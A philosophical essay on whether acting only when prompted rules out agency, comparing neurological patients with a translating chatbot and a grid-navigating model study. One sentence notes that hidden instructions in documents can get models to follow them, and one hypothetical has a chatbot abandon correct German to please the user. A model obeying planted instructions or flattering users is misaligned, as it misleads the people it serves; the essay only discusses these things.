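The condition can be dangerous. The parents of a 19-year-old woman left her on a bench in a Corsican village square one morning for a short rest, and found her in the same place after sunset. On another day she lay under a beach umbrella while the shade moved away from her, and was badly sunburned. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* tells what seems to be the same story and adds that she felt the heat, so her senses were apparently not the problem.

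Requests don't always restore normal behaviour. Neurologists who examined the young woman found that her activities tended to stop unless something external kept them going. In some patients, even repeated prompting fails. A former travelling salesman with damage to a connected region, the thalamus, would get dressed when hospital staff encouraged him, but then go back to bed or sit in an armchair for the rest of the day. The prompt conditional therefore holds better for these patients' short actions than for their long ones.

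The professor's answers were more than a bare regularity, because they fitted questions that nobody had prepared him for. Requests evidently released abilities in him, and perhaps they did more. He explained that he got up in the morning and carried out his duties without any enthusiasm, only because he felt he ought to, which sounds like a reason for complying. To test whether he had a goal of complying, one could give him a longer task, block the usual method, and later tell him that nobody needed the result. If he found another method and then stopped when told this, it would be hard to say that the request had merely released a routine.

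### Lost initiation or lost motivation?

The strongest reason to think that these patients have lost initiation is the contrast between what they can do and what they start doing. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* distinguishes their condition, auto-activation deficit, from apathy in which people have trouble planning. Patients with the deficit can't start thoughts or actions by themselves, but their responses to external prompts are relatively spared. The empty mind also fits this account, because someone who had only stopped wanting things might still daydream or remember a tune.

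But the patients do start some things. Some count compulsively without being asked. One of Laplane's first patients felt an "absolute necessity" to count until he reached a multiple of nine, and another couldn't stop counting the ceiling tiles in his bedroom. The professor got himself out of bed, though he had to force himself. Medical Xpress' *Dreaming is still possible even when the mind is blank* (2013) describes work by Isabelle Arnulf and colleagues, whose patients reported dreams when woken from REM sleep, the stage in which vivid dreams are common. These reports show that a brain with this damage can produce mental activity without a question from outside, but not that the patients could start an action, since dreaming isn't acting.

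The initiation account also doesn't easily explain why patients stop partway through an activity. If they lacked only the power to start, they should be able to carry on once somebody else had started them. Mr. M, the man in the Scientific American story, dived into his pool unprompted, swam a few strokes and stopped. He sank to the bottom, knew he was drowning, and kicked his way to the surface only when his daughter jumped in after him. She hadn't told him to swim, so "only on request" is a little too narrow a description of when patients act.

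A failure of motivation would explain the stopping, since people generally keep doing something only while it interests them. *Disconnecting force from money* reports an experiment on this, in which 13 patients with auto-activation deficit and 13 people with Parkinson's disease squeezed a hand grip in two tasks. In one, the experimenters told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, the amount of money they could win depended on how hard they squeezed. The experimenters also measured skin conductance, which changes with sweating, as a rough sign of emotional arousal. The people with Parkinson's disease, which often causes apathy too, were off their medication.

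The two groups didn't differ in how their grip followed instructions or how their skin responded to the money. But only the Parkinson's patients adjusted their grip to the amount at stake, while the patients with auto-activation deficit responded to the amount only emotionally. The researchers concluded that the damage disconnects movement from the emotional evaluation of rewards.

With 13 people in each group, finding no difference in the instructed task doesn't prove that the patients performed it equally well. The researchers' labels, "externally driven" for squeezing on instruction and "self-driven" for squeezing for money, are also a little misleading, because the experimenters prompted the squeezing in both tasks. The tasks differed in whether an instruction or the value of the prize was supposed to determine the force. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether the patients'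 effort depends on its outcome than about whether they can start without an outside trigger.

The best evidence for lost motivation comes from a single patient. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man whose strokes had damaged part of the basal ganglia on both sides. Before the strokes he was outgoing and loved music. Afterwards he lost his job, didn't get round to claiming unemployment benefit, and left his music system unassembled because he "couldn't be bothered".

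In one task, KD watched a light turn from red to amber to green and then had to move his eyes to a target. He earned more the sooner he moved after green, but paid a small fine if he moved before it. Starting an eye movement takes about a fifth of a second, so to earn well he had to gamble by starting the movement during amber. KD nearly always waited for green, making early movements on 8% of trials, compared with 42% for healthy volunteers.

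The second task paid for fast eye movements to one side but not to the other. The volunteers took 206 milliseconds on average to start moving their eyes towards the paid side and 219 towards the unpaid side, whereas KD took 235 and 236. An hour after a dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, his times were 211 and 238. The difference disappeared after four weeks off medication and returned when he took another drug, ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors. On ropinirole he talked more freely, took more interest in events and found a job.

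KD knew he was receiving treatment, so expectation may have contributed to his recovery. Adam and colleagues think practice made him faster in general, but practice wouldn't explain why the gap between the two sides came and went with the drugs. They also allow that he may have waited for green because he disliked risk, but that wouldn't explain the second task, which had no fines. They don't claim that every case of apathy is like his.

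The two accounts are similar. The patients in the grip experiment apparently registered what the money was worth, and the young woman on the beach felt the heat, but neither evaluation led to action as it normally would. One can call this a loss of motivation, because the value of an outcome no longer moves the patient to act, or a loss of initiation, because the patient no longer starts to act on what she feels. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* proposes a mechanism along these lines, in which one circuit turns emotional values into action and drives two others, for movement and for thought. If the first stops, so do the others, which would account for the patients' empty minds. The proposal is speculative, as its author acknowledges.

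This gives little support to the initiation view in philosophy, because the patients' feelings and wants no longer move them to act as they ordinarily would. A better example for the view would be someone who was still moved by what she wanted but could no longer do anything idly, such as drum her fingers.

Patients who act only on request still have agency, because agency is a capacity, and people keep capacities they aren't using, as a pianist does while asleep. Scientific American compares these patients to spectators of their own lives, and someone who thinks that an agent must set its own course could say that such a patient's family supplies the agency he lacks. But when the neurologist's question prompts the professor to answer, the professor himself understands the question, finds the words and says what he takes to be true. It would be odd to deny that this is an action just because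 he would otherwise have stayed silent, though he now acts in far fewer situations than he used to.

### Patients who use whatever is in front of them

A patient with damaged frontal lobes may pick up and use a glass that a doctor puts within reach, though nobody has asked him to. The French neurologist François Lhermitte named this *utilisation behaviour* and described five cases in *'Utilization behaviour' and its relation to lesions of the frontal lobes* (1983). *Sense of agency in health and disease* gives the example of a patient who puts on a pair of spectacles lying nearby, then a second pair on top of the first.

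A whole setting can have the same effect. When someone told one of Lhermitte's patients that he was in an art gallery, he began to look round and comment on the pictures. *Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014) describes another patient, a former teacher, who started teaching the doctors who had brought him into a lecture room with a board and pens.

Patients with utilisation behaviour respond to nearly everything as a prompt, unlike people with auto-activation deficit, who wait for one. Lhermitte wrote that for his patients the presentation of an object "implies the order to grasp and use" it. Taken literally, this would mean that they think the doctor has asked them to use it. His procedure makes that misunderstanding quite possible, since a healthy person might also wonder what a doctor wanted if he placed a glass beside her hand, though she would probably ask him.

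Shallice, Burgess and colleagues (1989), in *The origins of utilisation behaviour*, gave a patient other tasks to do and didn't draw his attention to the objects nearby. He picked them up and used them anyway, mostly in the short gaps between tasks. He did so more often during tasks that involved listening and speaking than during tasks that occupied his eyes and hands. They called this *incidental* utilisation behaviour, to distinguish it from the *induced* kind that appears only with Lhermitte's procedure. A mistaken belief about the doctor's wishes doesn't explain the incidental kind well, since the doctor had asked for something else.

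Studies disagree about how common the incidental kind is. In *Utilization behavior* (2010), Besnard, Allain and colleagues compared the existing procedures with a new one in 35 patients and 35 healthy people. In the new procedure, a patient describes an everyday activity while the examiner suddenly uncovers some objects. In a later study, the same group used all three procedures with 30 patients who had frontal damage. They found no incidental cases, but three patients showed the behaviour with Lhermitte's procedure and 12 with the new one. Yet Iaccarino and colleagues cite a study in which 66% of patients with a dementia affecting the frontal lobes showed the incidental kind. Differences in disease and in how patients were observed may explain much of the disagreement.

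The movements can be highly organised. According to Iaccarino and colleagues, a patient with utilisation behaviour can hang a picture, which means taking measurements, fetching a hammer and doing things in the right order, so the behaviour is more than a reflex. But the example of the two pairs of spectacles suggests a limit, because the patient puts on each pair correctly even though the second does nothing for their sight. As in a habit, the steps serve an outcome without the patient checking whether it is worth having. A stricter test would be to make using the object pointless or unpleasant and see whether the patient leaves it alone.

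### Inhibition, goals and ownership

Lhermitte attributed the behaviour to a loss of inhibition. In his account, the parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain, respond to things a person sees and touches. The frontal lobes normally hold these responses back, and frontal damage releases them. Shallice and colleagues gave a more detailed account, based on a model in which familiar objects activate stored action routines that compete with one another. A supervisory system in the frontal lobes intervenes when the situation calls for something other than the strongest routine. If this system is damaged, the patient carries out the strongest routine anyway. This account fits the behaviour seen in the gaps between tasks, when no instructed routine is competing.

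The account predicts that patients who use objects in this way will do badly on tests of such control. *A contribution to the study of environmental dependency phenomena* compared 60 neurological patients and found no relationship between performance on those tests and dependence on the environment. Perhaps the tests measure a different kind of control. The researchers preferred a *social hypothesis*, on which patients have trouble understanding what the examiner has in mind, so a patient could have the goal of complying but be wrong about what counts as complying. The hypothesis fits induced utilisation behaviour much better than incidental utilisation behaviour.

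The patients may also have lost the ability to start actions from within. Iaccarino and colleagues describe a theory on which one system, near the midline of the brain, handles internally guided actions and another handles externally guided ones. On this theory, damage to the first system leaves the second in control. Lost initiation can't be the whole explanation, because the professor had also nearly stopped starting actions from within, and he sat still. Weakened inhibition is the obvious candidate to explain why a glass prompts one patient to act and not the other.

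On a related theory, the patients have lost a clear sense of their own goals. A person with no clear representation of what she is trying to do has no way to recognise picking up the glass as a departure from it. This would be a loss of motivation only in a loose sense, since the patients are still active. The theory helps explain why their own actions don't surprise them. A patient with utilisation behaviour says that he wanted to do what he did, whereas a patient with an *anarchic hand*, which grasps things against his will, complains that the arm is moving by itself.

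The patient's claim that he wanted to put on the spectacles doesn't settle whether he acted intentionally. These patients give superficial explanations when doctors challenge them, and Carruthers warns that people easily explain their behaviour by desires that played no part in it. The patient may see himself wearing spectacles and infer that he wanted to put them on. But his claim isn't obviously false. He may have felt a brief urge when he noticed the spectacles, with nothing left to make him question it.

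The best argument that these patients have lost agency itself relies on interactional asymmetry, because the surroundings, not the patient, seem to be the source of the exchange. When the objects on the table change, so does the patient's behaviour. That is a serious loss of what Lhermitte called autonomy, but the patient still contributes a great deal. A glass on a table doesn't contain instructions for drinking, and the former teacher had to find something to say to the doctors. Telling such a patient something can also change what he does. Iaccarino and colleagues suggest that if a patient can't let go of an object when the examiner urges him to, he probably has a grasping reflex instead. A patient who can put the glass down when asked still has some control over what he does with it, though he needed the request to use that control.

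## A chatbot that answers a message

A tenant in Berlin has written a letter in English telling her landlord that the boiler broke on Monday and asking him to send somebody by Friday. She pastes it into a chatbot and adds, "Please translate this into German." A few seconds later she has a German letter that addresses the landlord as *Sie*, the formal "you", which is right for a landlord she hardly knows.

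The chatbot would have produced nothing if the tenant hadn't written to it. According to the argument from prompting, this shows that it didn't act, because agency requires initiating action and a prompt sets off everything the chatbot produces. But a bilingual friend wouldn't have translated the letter without being asked either, and translating it would plainly have been something the friend did.

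### The missing premise

The argument from "a prompt sets off every output" to "the system initiates nothing" isn't valid without the further premise that a system never initiates what a prompt sets off. The guest with the candies and the clerk with her letters show that this premise is false of people. Nearly everyone, whatever their theory of action, counts what the guest and the clerk do as action, so the examples refute the premise without broadening the concept of agency.

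A defender could instead claim that an agent must be *able* to act unprompted, even if she often acts on request. The friend sometimes does things that nobody asked for, such as ringing the next day to ask about the boiler, whereas a simple chatbot never does. This claim is more plausible, but the professor's case counts against it, because his answers to his neurologist were actions although he had lost most of this ability. A patient slightly worse off might do nothing at all until somebody spoke to her. It would be strange if her answers stopped being actions when she lost the last of her unprompted movements. If she is an agent and the chatbot isn't, the difference must lie in something other than the need for a prompt.

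### The source of the exchange

Barandiaran and Almendros judge ChatGPT by the three requirements for minimal agency: individuality, norms of one's own, and interactional asymmetry, which means being the source of one's exchange with the surroundings. Prompting matters most for the third. They describe the chatbot as passive because a prompt pushes it and it then rolls down a fixed, though probabilistic, path to the next output. They also mention a hospital patient in a nurse's care, who benefits from what happens but isn't the source of it.

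Even so, they find that ChatGPT fails this requirement only partially. The tokens the model has already produced are part of its input, so they shape what follows. If the letter opened with "Sehr geehrter Herr Brandt", the rest will be formal, whereas after "Lieber Jonas" it will probably be chatty. Models can partly escape the downhill path by "rewriting the landscape they roll through", and an agent loop lets them do more of this.

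Interactional asymmetry therefore comes in degrees, and the prompt determines only who goes first. It's hard to see why that should decide whether the chatbot is an agent. A chess player with the black pieces always moves second but still chooses their own moves.

The other two requirements do more to exclude the chatbot. A bacterium makes its own membrane, and Barandiaran and Almendros allow that a person may also sustain herself as an individual through a network of habits that her actions maintain. The chatbot does neither, since engineers keep it running and translating the letter doesn't change the model's parameters. It also has no norms of its own. A bacterium that swims the wrong way may starve, but if the chatbot mistranslates "boiler", the problem is only the tenant's. The standards it meets come from its training, in which developers decided what counted as an error.

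Barandiaran and Almendros add that ChatGPT never realises it has made a mistake unless somebody prompts it to look. This is weaker evidence against agency than it used to be, because models that write out their working often correct mistakes before they answer. But Barandiaran and Almendros think an agent needs a stake in getting things right, and correcting a mistake doesn't give a model one.

They acknowledge that not everybody agrees. Philosophers who explain the mind as inference over inner representations can easily accept language models as agents. Someone who reads that it will rain infers that she should take an umbrella, and a model can draw the same inference and tell her to take one. The dispute is then over whether agency requires a self-sustaining organisation, and it would remain even if chatbots started half of their conversations.

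### Speech and its stimulus

We can also distinguish the friend from the chatbot by how their words relate to their surroundings. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* separates *productivity*, the power to build new structures out of given elements, from *creativity*, the use of that power in ways that suit the occasion but that no identifiable stimulus determines. On this view, people have both, but language models have only productivity. The preprint counts even an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős as merely productive. The disproof was new and correct, but an input started every model run that contributed to it.

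One objection is that human speech also has causes, which are just too numerous and tangled to trace. The preprint replies that this assumes what is in dispute, and that more hidden causes wouldn't explain how people, who could say anything, regularly find words that others recognise as fitting. It doesn't claim that science could never explain this.

The reply has some force against anyone who is sure that every remark has a sufficient cause. But people and models may seem to differ here partly because observers know more about a model's input. Anyone can identify the chatbot's input, because the software keeps a copy of it. It is much harder to say what *in* the input led to a particular word. The chatbot may have used *Sie* because of the word "landlord", the surname in the greeting or the stiff tone. To find out, one has to change the letter and see what happens, much as one would with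 the friend.

The friend's translation is also a response to an identifiable stimulus, the same message. If her translation counts as an action, then an action can be tied to a stimulus. The preprint could say that she is free in general because she could have talked about something else. That claim concerns what she can do across many occasions, and the tenant's request neither supports nor refutes it.

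More basically, stimulus-freedom excludes too much as a condition of agency. A bacterium swimming towards sugar is the standard example of minimal agency, and sugar is a clearly identifiable stimulus. The two arguments against the chatbot's agency therefore can't both rest on necessary conditions for agency in general. The preprint is better read as describing something special about human speech, which is how it presents its topic.

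According to the preprint, if engineers started the chatbot from a random input instead of a message, its acting at random wouldn't be enough. It would also have to say appropriate things, and in more than the *functional* sense that its outputs serve human ends. When developers improved GPT-3 and then GPT-4, they were fitting the models' outputs more closely to what people wanted.

This seems right about randomness. But the friend's German also has to meet standards that other people set, and she learned them partly through correction. If her words are appropriate in a deeper sense, that is presumably because she means something by them or cares whether the boiler gets fixed. The argument then depends again on whether the speaker has purposes of her own, and no longer on the absence of a stimulus.

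### Writing an agent as a function

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* rests its case partly on what a language model is: a learned mapping from an input to probabilities of outputs. Does having this form count against agency? In machine learning, a *policy* is a function from what a system has observed so far to the probabilities of its next actions. We can write

$$\pi(a \mid h)$$

for the probability that the system does $a$ next, given its history $h$. For the friend, $h$ includes the tenant's message, a bad night's sleep and twenty years of friendship. If people like her in exactly these circumstances would translate the letter nine times out of ten, then $\pi(\text{translate} \mid h) = 0.9$. For a vending machine in good order, $\pi(\text{crisps} \mid \text{crisps button}) = 1$.

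One can write a policy for anything whose next action has a probability. Even an initiation theorist could accept that a policy gives the probabilities of the friend's actions, and add that she settles which one happens. Since the friend and the vending machine both have policies, having one doesn't determine whether a system is an agent. This answers the part of the objection that rests on form, without changing the notion of agency.

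Like the friend, a chatbot's model has inner states that produce its outputs, and some of them appear to represent things. This counts against the objection that the friend's policy merely summarises her behaviour, whereas the chatbot's policy is all there is to the chatbot. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a description of the board. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to read the position from the model's internal activity. The probe judged whether each square was black, white or empty, and was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

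*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* would call any such meaning *derived*, like the meaning of "22°C" on a thermometer, which depends on people to interpret it. The comparison doesn't quite fit models, because Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence that models' outputs depend on their internal representations. That dependence doesn't require anybody to read the representations with a probe. But a thermostat also uses its temperature reading without anyone interpreting it, so this alone doesn't show much of a mind.

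The policy reply does nothing about prompting, which shows up as a feature of the chatbot's particular policy:

$$\pi(\text{no output} \mid h) = 1 \quad \text{unless } h \text{ ends with a message}$$

For the friend, the corresponding probability is below 1 at many moments when nobody has just spoken to her. Someone who thinks this difference matters can describe it in terms of policies.

### Drawing a word and choosing one

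The tenant's letter ends, "I look forward to your reply." Translating this into German, the model writes "Ich freue mich auf Ihre" and then gives "Antwort" a probability of, say, 0.55 and "Rückmeldung" 0.40. Both words are fine here. The software draws at random and gets "Rückmeldung". If the tenant runs the request again, she may get "Antwort".

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* argues that this variation is not choice among alternatives, though it may look like it. An action is free because the agent is its author and can answer for it, and randomness makes an output unpredictable without giving it an author. This is surely correct about the random draw, since nothing in it weighs "Rückmeldung" against "Antwort". The same reasoning lies behind the worry that an uncaused act of will would be mere luck.

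The translation as a whole could still involve choice, however. A human translator also has to pick between equally good words, and we still say she is translating. If anything in the chatbot counts as choosing, it is the earlier calculation, which gave high probabilities to two suitable words and almost none to "Waschmaschine". Developers can also switch off the randomness so that the software always takes the most probable token. The letter would still be a translation, and any agency the chatbot has would presumably be unchanged.

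*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* extends its objection to this calculation, and to models that write out several lines of reasoning and select one. It argues that these systems select by likelihood, consistency or a score somebody else defined, and never recognise a reason *as* a reason. If a model generates five explanations and returns the most common one, it hasn't endorsed that explanation as its own conclusion.

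That description fits a majority vote, but it less clearly fits a model that writes "this is a landlord, so use *Sie*" and then uses *Sie*. To apply it to the model, one would have to show either that the written reason didn't affect the result or that affecting the result isn't enough. The paper mainly argues the second, because it holds that a reason must mean something to the system itself.

The paper's conclusion is also only about whether models can be morally responsible. On its account, responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments and take its actions as its own. As far as anyone knows, a cat can do neither, but it still acts when it pushes a glass off the table. So one could accept the paper's whole argument and still think that the chatbot is an agent in the way a cat is.

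### Goals that come from someone else

The tenant wanted a translation, and the chatbot had no such aim until she asked. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) describes an agent as a system that things can be *up to*, a phrase taken from Helen Steward. An electric door and a person both interact with their surroundings, but only the person has some control over how. What is up to an agent depends on its environment, the ways it can act there, and its individual history of learning and action. The agent's actions change all three.

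Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that every autonomous system begins with goals given to it from outside, by a programmer or, metaphorically, by nature. An agent then develops *new* goals while it pursues the old ones. For example, a capuchin monkey looking for food learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone, and then starts cracking open whatever it finds.

The chatbot doesn't do this in the exchange with the tenant. Choosing *Sie* is a means to a good translation, and once the letter is finished, the chatbot isn't still trying to do anything. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language-model systems of the time weren't yet agents, though they thought systems meeting their conditions might exist by the time their article appeared. They were encouraged by a simulated town whose characters kept a record of their experiences. After one character invited others to a Valentine's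 party, some of them changed their plans for the day. Many chat services now save notes about a user between conversations. These notes provide some of the history that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil ask for, but they don't produce new goals on their own.

It is reasonable to require new goals over an agent's life as a whole, but not in a single action. The friend needn't form a new goal while she translates the letter, and neither would a man who can no longer form memories, though he will have forgotten the letter by the evening. He still has the history of his earlier life, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil could say that this makes him the individual he is. A model's training isn't a history of that kind, since every conversation starts from the same training.

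Chai and Railton would ask how much agency the chatbot has, and of what sort. They list seven capacities that a system can have to varying degrees. It can represent its surroundings, have goals, expect some behaviours to turn out better than others, decide on that basis, plan and monitor what it does, and learn when results differ from what it expected. The seventh capacity is autonomy, which is using the other six without outside control. A sponge larva, which swims towards light and finds a place to settle, has modest capacities of this kind. So does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when the floor is dusty. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is a limited kind of agent.

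Because autonomy is one capacity among seven, a system can get its goals from a user and still have considerable agency. But this gives only limited support to the agency of the tenant's chatbot. Chai and Railton say that the earlier versions of ChatGPT "only react to prompts", whose content controls the responses. They contrast these with an assistant that, when asked to buy a cinema ticket, checks what is on, reads reviews and considers the user's tastes without being told to. It initiates those steps in an ordinary sense, even though a request started the process. A chatbot shows a little of the same initiative if it translates the letter and adds, unasked, that "Friday" might be too soon for a landlord to respond.

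This reply does change the notion of agency. The argument from prompting treats agency as something a system either has or lacks, whereas Chai and Railton treat it as a profile. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil resist this kind of move because they think calling something an agent changes how people treat it. For example, someone whose cat likes knocking things over stops leaving mugs on the table. People *rely* on machines but *trust* other people, and they need to know which attitude is appropriate. That is a good reason to want a threshold for some purposes, but it doesn't show that a sharp one exists. How far to rely on a chatbot seems to depend more on its particular capacities than on whether it is an agent.

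### What the request does

The conditional "if the tenant asks for a translation, the chatbot translates" is true. As with the clerk, we can ask what makes it true, and small changes to the exchange help separate the four readings.

A bare regularity between input and output leaves out much of what the chatbot does. The tenant's letter contains a second request, "please send somebody by Friday", and the chatbot translates this request rather than replying to it. So it doesn't simply respond to whatever demand appears in its input. But people have hidden instructions in documents and got models to follow them, which is a little like the patient who uses any object within reach. If the tenant accidentally pastes only half of the letter, a good chatbot will translate what is there and mention that the text stops mid-sentence.

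The message clearly releases an ability. Like the retired pianist, the model had its ability before anybody asked for a performance.

It's harder to find a conditional intention in the chatbot. A system prompt might contain a conditional instruction, such as "If the user pastes a letter, translate it," but the developer wrote it. The chatbot doesn't seem to have made its own decision in advance, as the clerk did. Training adjusted its parameters until it responded helpfully. In this respect, it is more like someone in whom a hypnotist has planted a response.

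The best evidence for a goal of complying comes from clarifying questions. Suppose the letter begins "Dear Robin" and doesn't make clear whether Robin is a friend or an official. The chatbot has to choose between the informal *du* and the formal *Sie* in German, so it may ask the tenant who Robin is. Asking helps her get the translation she wants, even though the question isn't itself a translation.

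Chatbots learn to ask such questions in training, but the clerk may have learned to ask from her manager, too. Training explains how a disposition came about without settling whether it amounts to a goal. Familiar examples are still less convincing, because developers may have prepared the chatbot for them. An ambiguity that was unlikely to come up in training would be a better test.

Refusals could also help show whether a chatbot's response serves an aim. Suppose the chatbot won't translate a threat that a user wants to send to his neighbour, but will translate the same words for a neighbour who has received them and wants to show them to the police. Its refusal then depends on what the translation is for. If it refuses both times, it may be reacting to the threatening words. A prompt still triggers each refusal, so neither result counts against the claim that the chatbot only responds.

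Withdrawing the request helped to show what the clerk was aiming at, but it isn't a useful test of the chatbot. When the tenant presses "stop", the application ends the call, so the model has no opportunity to stop for itself. If she waits until the reply is finished to write that she no longer needs the translation, the chatbot has already stopped translating.

In this exchange, the message triggers an ability the chatbot already has, and the chatbot behaves in several respects as if its goal were to give the tenant what she wants. A single conversation can't show whether it has that goal or has just learned a very large number of suitable responses in training. Testing this would require varying the value of the outcome, as experimenters did with rats.

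### Model, conversation or character

If there is a goal behind the friend's reply, it is clearly hers, because she has one body and one life. It is less clear what would have the goal behind a chatbot's reply. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say what "the system" in GPT is. The candidates are the hardware, which does its work whatever program is running; the model, which is a set of operations that transforms whatever numbers come in; and the text, which changes with every token.

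The *model* is an obvious candidate for the agent, since it can translate and it lasts. But while it translates the tenant's letter, copies of the same parameters may be writing a poem for somebody else and playing chess with a third person. Only a very general aim could explain all of this. The model also can't learn from the exchange.

The *conversation*, meaning the model running on this particular transcript, is a better candidate. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest it in reply to what they consider potentially the most serious threat to the idea that chatbots have beliefs and desires, which is that a slightly different prompt can lead to very different behaviour. A being with desires should pursue them by different means in different circumstances, but a system whose aims appear to change with every rephrasing doesn't seem to have desires. Perhaps, though, each conversation is a separate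 agent. An instance playing chess would then have the goal of winning and no interest in poetry, and the reverse would be true of an instance asked for a poem.

Some evidence suggests that a conversation's history affects how a chatbot behaves later in it. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the split, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. An early ChatGPT model tended to make more generous proposals after playing the responder. A later model's proposals didn't change, but it asked for less as responder after playing the proposer.

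Treating the conversation as the agent complicates the argument from prompting, because the tenant's first message helps to create the agent and its goal rather than prompting an existing agent. Her later messages do prompt an existing agent. The conversation is also a very short-lived candidate for agency, and she wrote half of its history.

The third candidate is the *character* that the chatbot presents, the courteous assistant who says "Of course, here is your letter." It is the same from one conversation to the next, so it could have a lasting goal. It also fits well with Goldstein and Levinstein's other reply to the problem of unstable behaviour, which is that a single aim, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the variation. Suppose the tenant writes, "I'd have thought *du* was fine here," and the chatbot drops *Sie* at once, though the landlord is a stranger. This looks unstable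 if the aim is correct German, but it is consistent if the aim is to please her.

But an aim as loose as pleasing the user can be made to fit almost any reply. It explains a reply only if we can also use it to predict when the chatbot will disappoint the user, for example by insisting on *Sie* because a rude letter would please her less in the end. Goldstein and Levinstein want researchers to measure how stable models' behaviour is across different prompts, and they leave the question open until then.

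One can also doubt whether a character can do anything. Sherlock Holmes solves crimes in London only in the sense that Conan Doyle wrote that he did. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the chatbot to a phantom, whose words come from outside the user but whom the user partly imagines, though they prefer to think of it as a library that talks. The assistant differs from Holmes because no novelist decides what it says, and the German letter is real and will reach a real landlord. But the assistant seems to be a pattern in how the model behaves across conversations. If so, attributing a goal to the character describes the model's dispositions without adding another agent.

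In this exchange, the conversation seems the best candidate for the agent, because the goal of translating this letter came with the tenant's request and affects only this transcript. The conversation gets its dispositions from the model, as the friend gets hers from her brain and upbringing. People who want an agent that persists and learns will find the conversation too limited, and may prefer to treat a chat service with long-term memory as the agent.

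### What each theory makes of the argument

Everyone can accept that a prompt triggers the chatbot's outputs, since that is a fact about the software. The theories differ on the other premises and on what the chatbot lacks.

| Theory | Does agency require initiating action? | Can a system initiate what a prompt sets off? | Is the chatbot an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation view | Yes, through a special power to start actions | Yes, as the guest does | Apparently not, since nothing in it has this power |
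| Standard view | Yes, but this only means that the right mental states cause the action | Yes | Only if it has such states, which is unsettled |
| Minimal agency, as Barandiaran and Almendros apply it | Yes, as one of three requirements | To some degree | No, mainly because it doesn't sustain itself or have its own norms |
| Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil | Yes, since what it does must be up to it | Yes, if it also develops goals of its own | Not yet |
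| Chai and Railton | It is one capacity among several | Yes, when it takes steps nobody specified | To a small degree at most, for chatbots that only react |

The initiation theorist denies that the chatbot has the power to settle what it writes. Software usually gets its "random" numbers from a formula, and anyone who knew the formula's starting number could predict them. Apart from small irregularities in the hardware, the transcript, the parameters and that number would then settle every word of the letter, leaving nothing for the chatbot to settle. If the numbers came from a physical source such as radioactive decay, something would be left open, but chance would settle it. An opponent can fairly reply that the friend's brain may be no different, but that is an objection to the initiation view in general and doesn't help to show that the chatbot has this power.

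None of these verdicts depends much on the tenant's message. Suppose a timer, rather than a message, started her chatbot at unpredictable moments and made it translate something from her files. The initiation theorist would still find no special power in the chatbot, and a defender of the standard view would still want to know about its mental states. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would ask whether it had developed any goals of its own. Barandiaran and Almendros might not grant it more interactional asymmetry, because minimal agency requires the agent as a whole to drive the behaviour, and a timer is an isolated part.

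## A language model given a goal

Researchers give a language model a goal that anyone can check, such as reaching a marked square, and then change the surroundings to find out whether the model pursues its user's goal or has only learned to write suitable replies.

### Steering through a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. For each move, they sent it the current grid as text, with # for a wall, A for its own position and G for the goal, and told it to reach G in as few steps as possible. The model reasoned briefly and answered "up", "down", "left" or "right". A program then moved A and sent the new grid, so every step was a response to a prompt.

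The grids were 7 to 15 squares across and ranged from open floors to mazes. In the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves lay on a shortest route to G, compared with 78.7% in the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors, but a third of its moves in the densest mazes were wrong.

A model could do fairly well on some grids just by habit, such as preferring to go right. To check for this, the researchers mirrored and rotated the grids and swapped the start with the goal. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. The swap is the most informative change because it reverses the moves that lead to the goal. The model's moves changed accordingly, as goal-directed action requires.

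Arghal and colleagues also added keys and doors to the grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached G in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, the model reached G in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. This behaviour is a little like that of the patients who use whatever object is within reach. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Their prompt may have contributed, since it explained at length how to use keys, even when there was no door.

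### Looking for the goal inside the model

A model that fails to reach G may lack the goal, or it may have the goal and misjudge where things are. To tell these apart, Arghal and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before it started to reason. As in the Othello research, they trained a probe to predict from this activity what each square contained.

The best probe labelled roughly 70% of the squares correctly. It usually found G, but it tended to label neighbouring squares as G too. When it had to choose a single square for G, it was off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest grids. It was worse at finding walls. The activity seems to contain a blurred map that is most accurate around the things that matter for the task.

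The researchers then worked out the best moves on the blurred map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among them. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right on the map. The researchers conclude that many of the model's mistakes came from a poor map and not from a failure to pursue its goal.

This is plausible, but the figures are weaker evidence than they look. Only four moves are possible, and two are often equally good, so even a map with random errors would make some of the mistaken moves look correct. The real grid also usually predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they reduced a blurred location to a single square. The map did better when they allowed several possible locations, though allowing more locations presumably makes more moves count as right.

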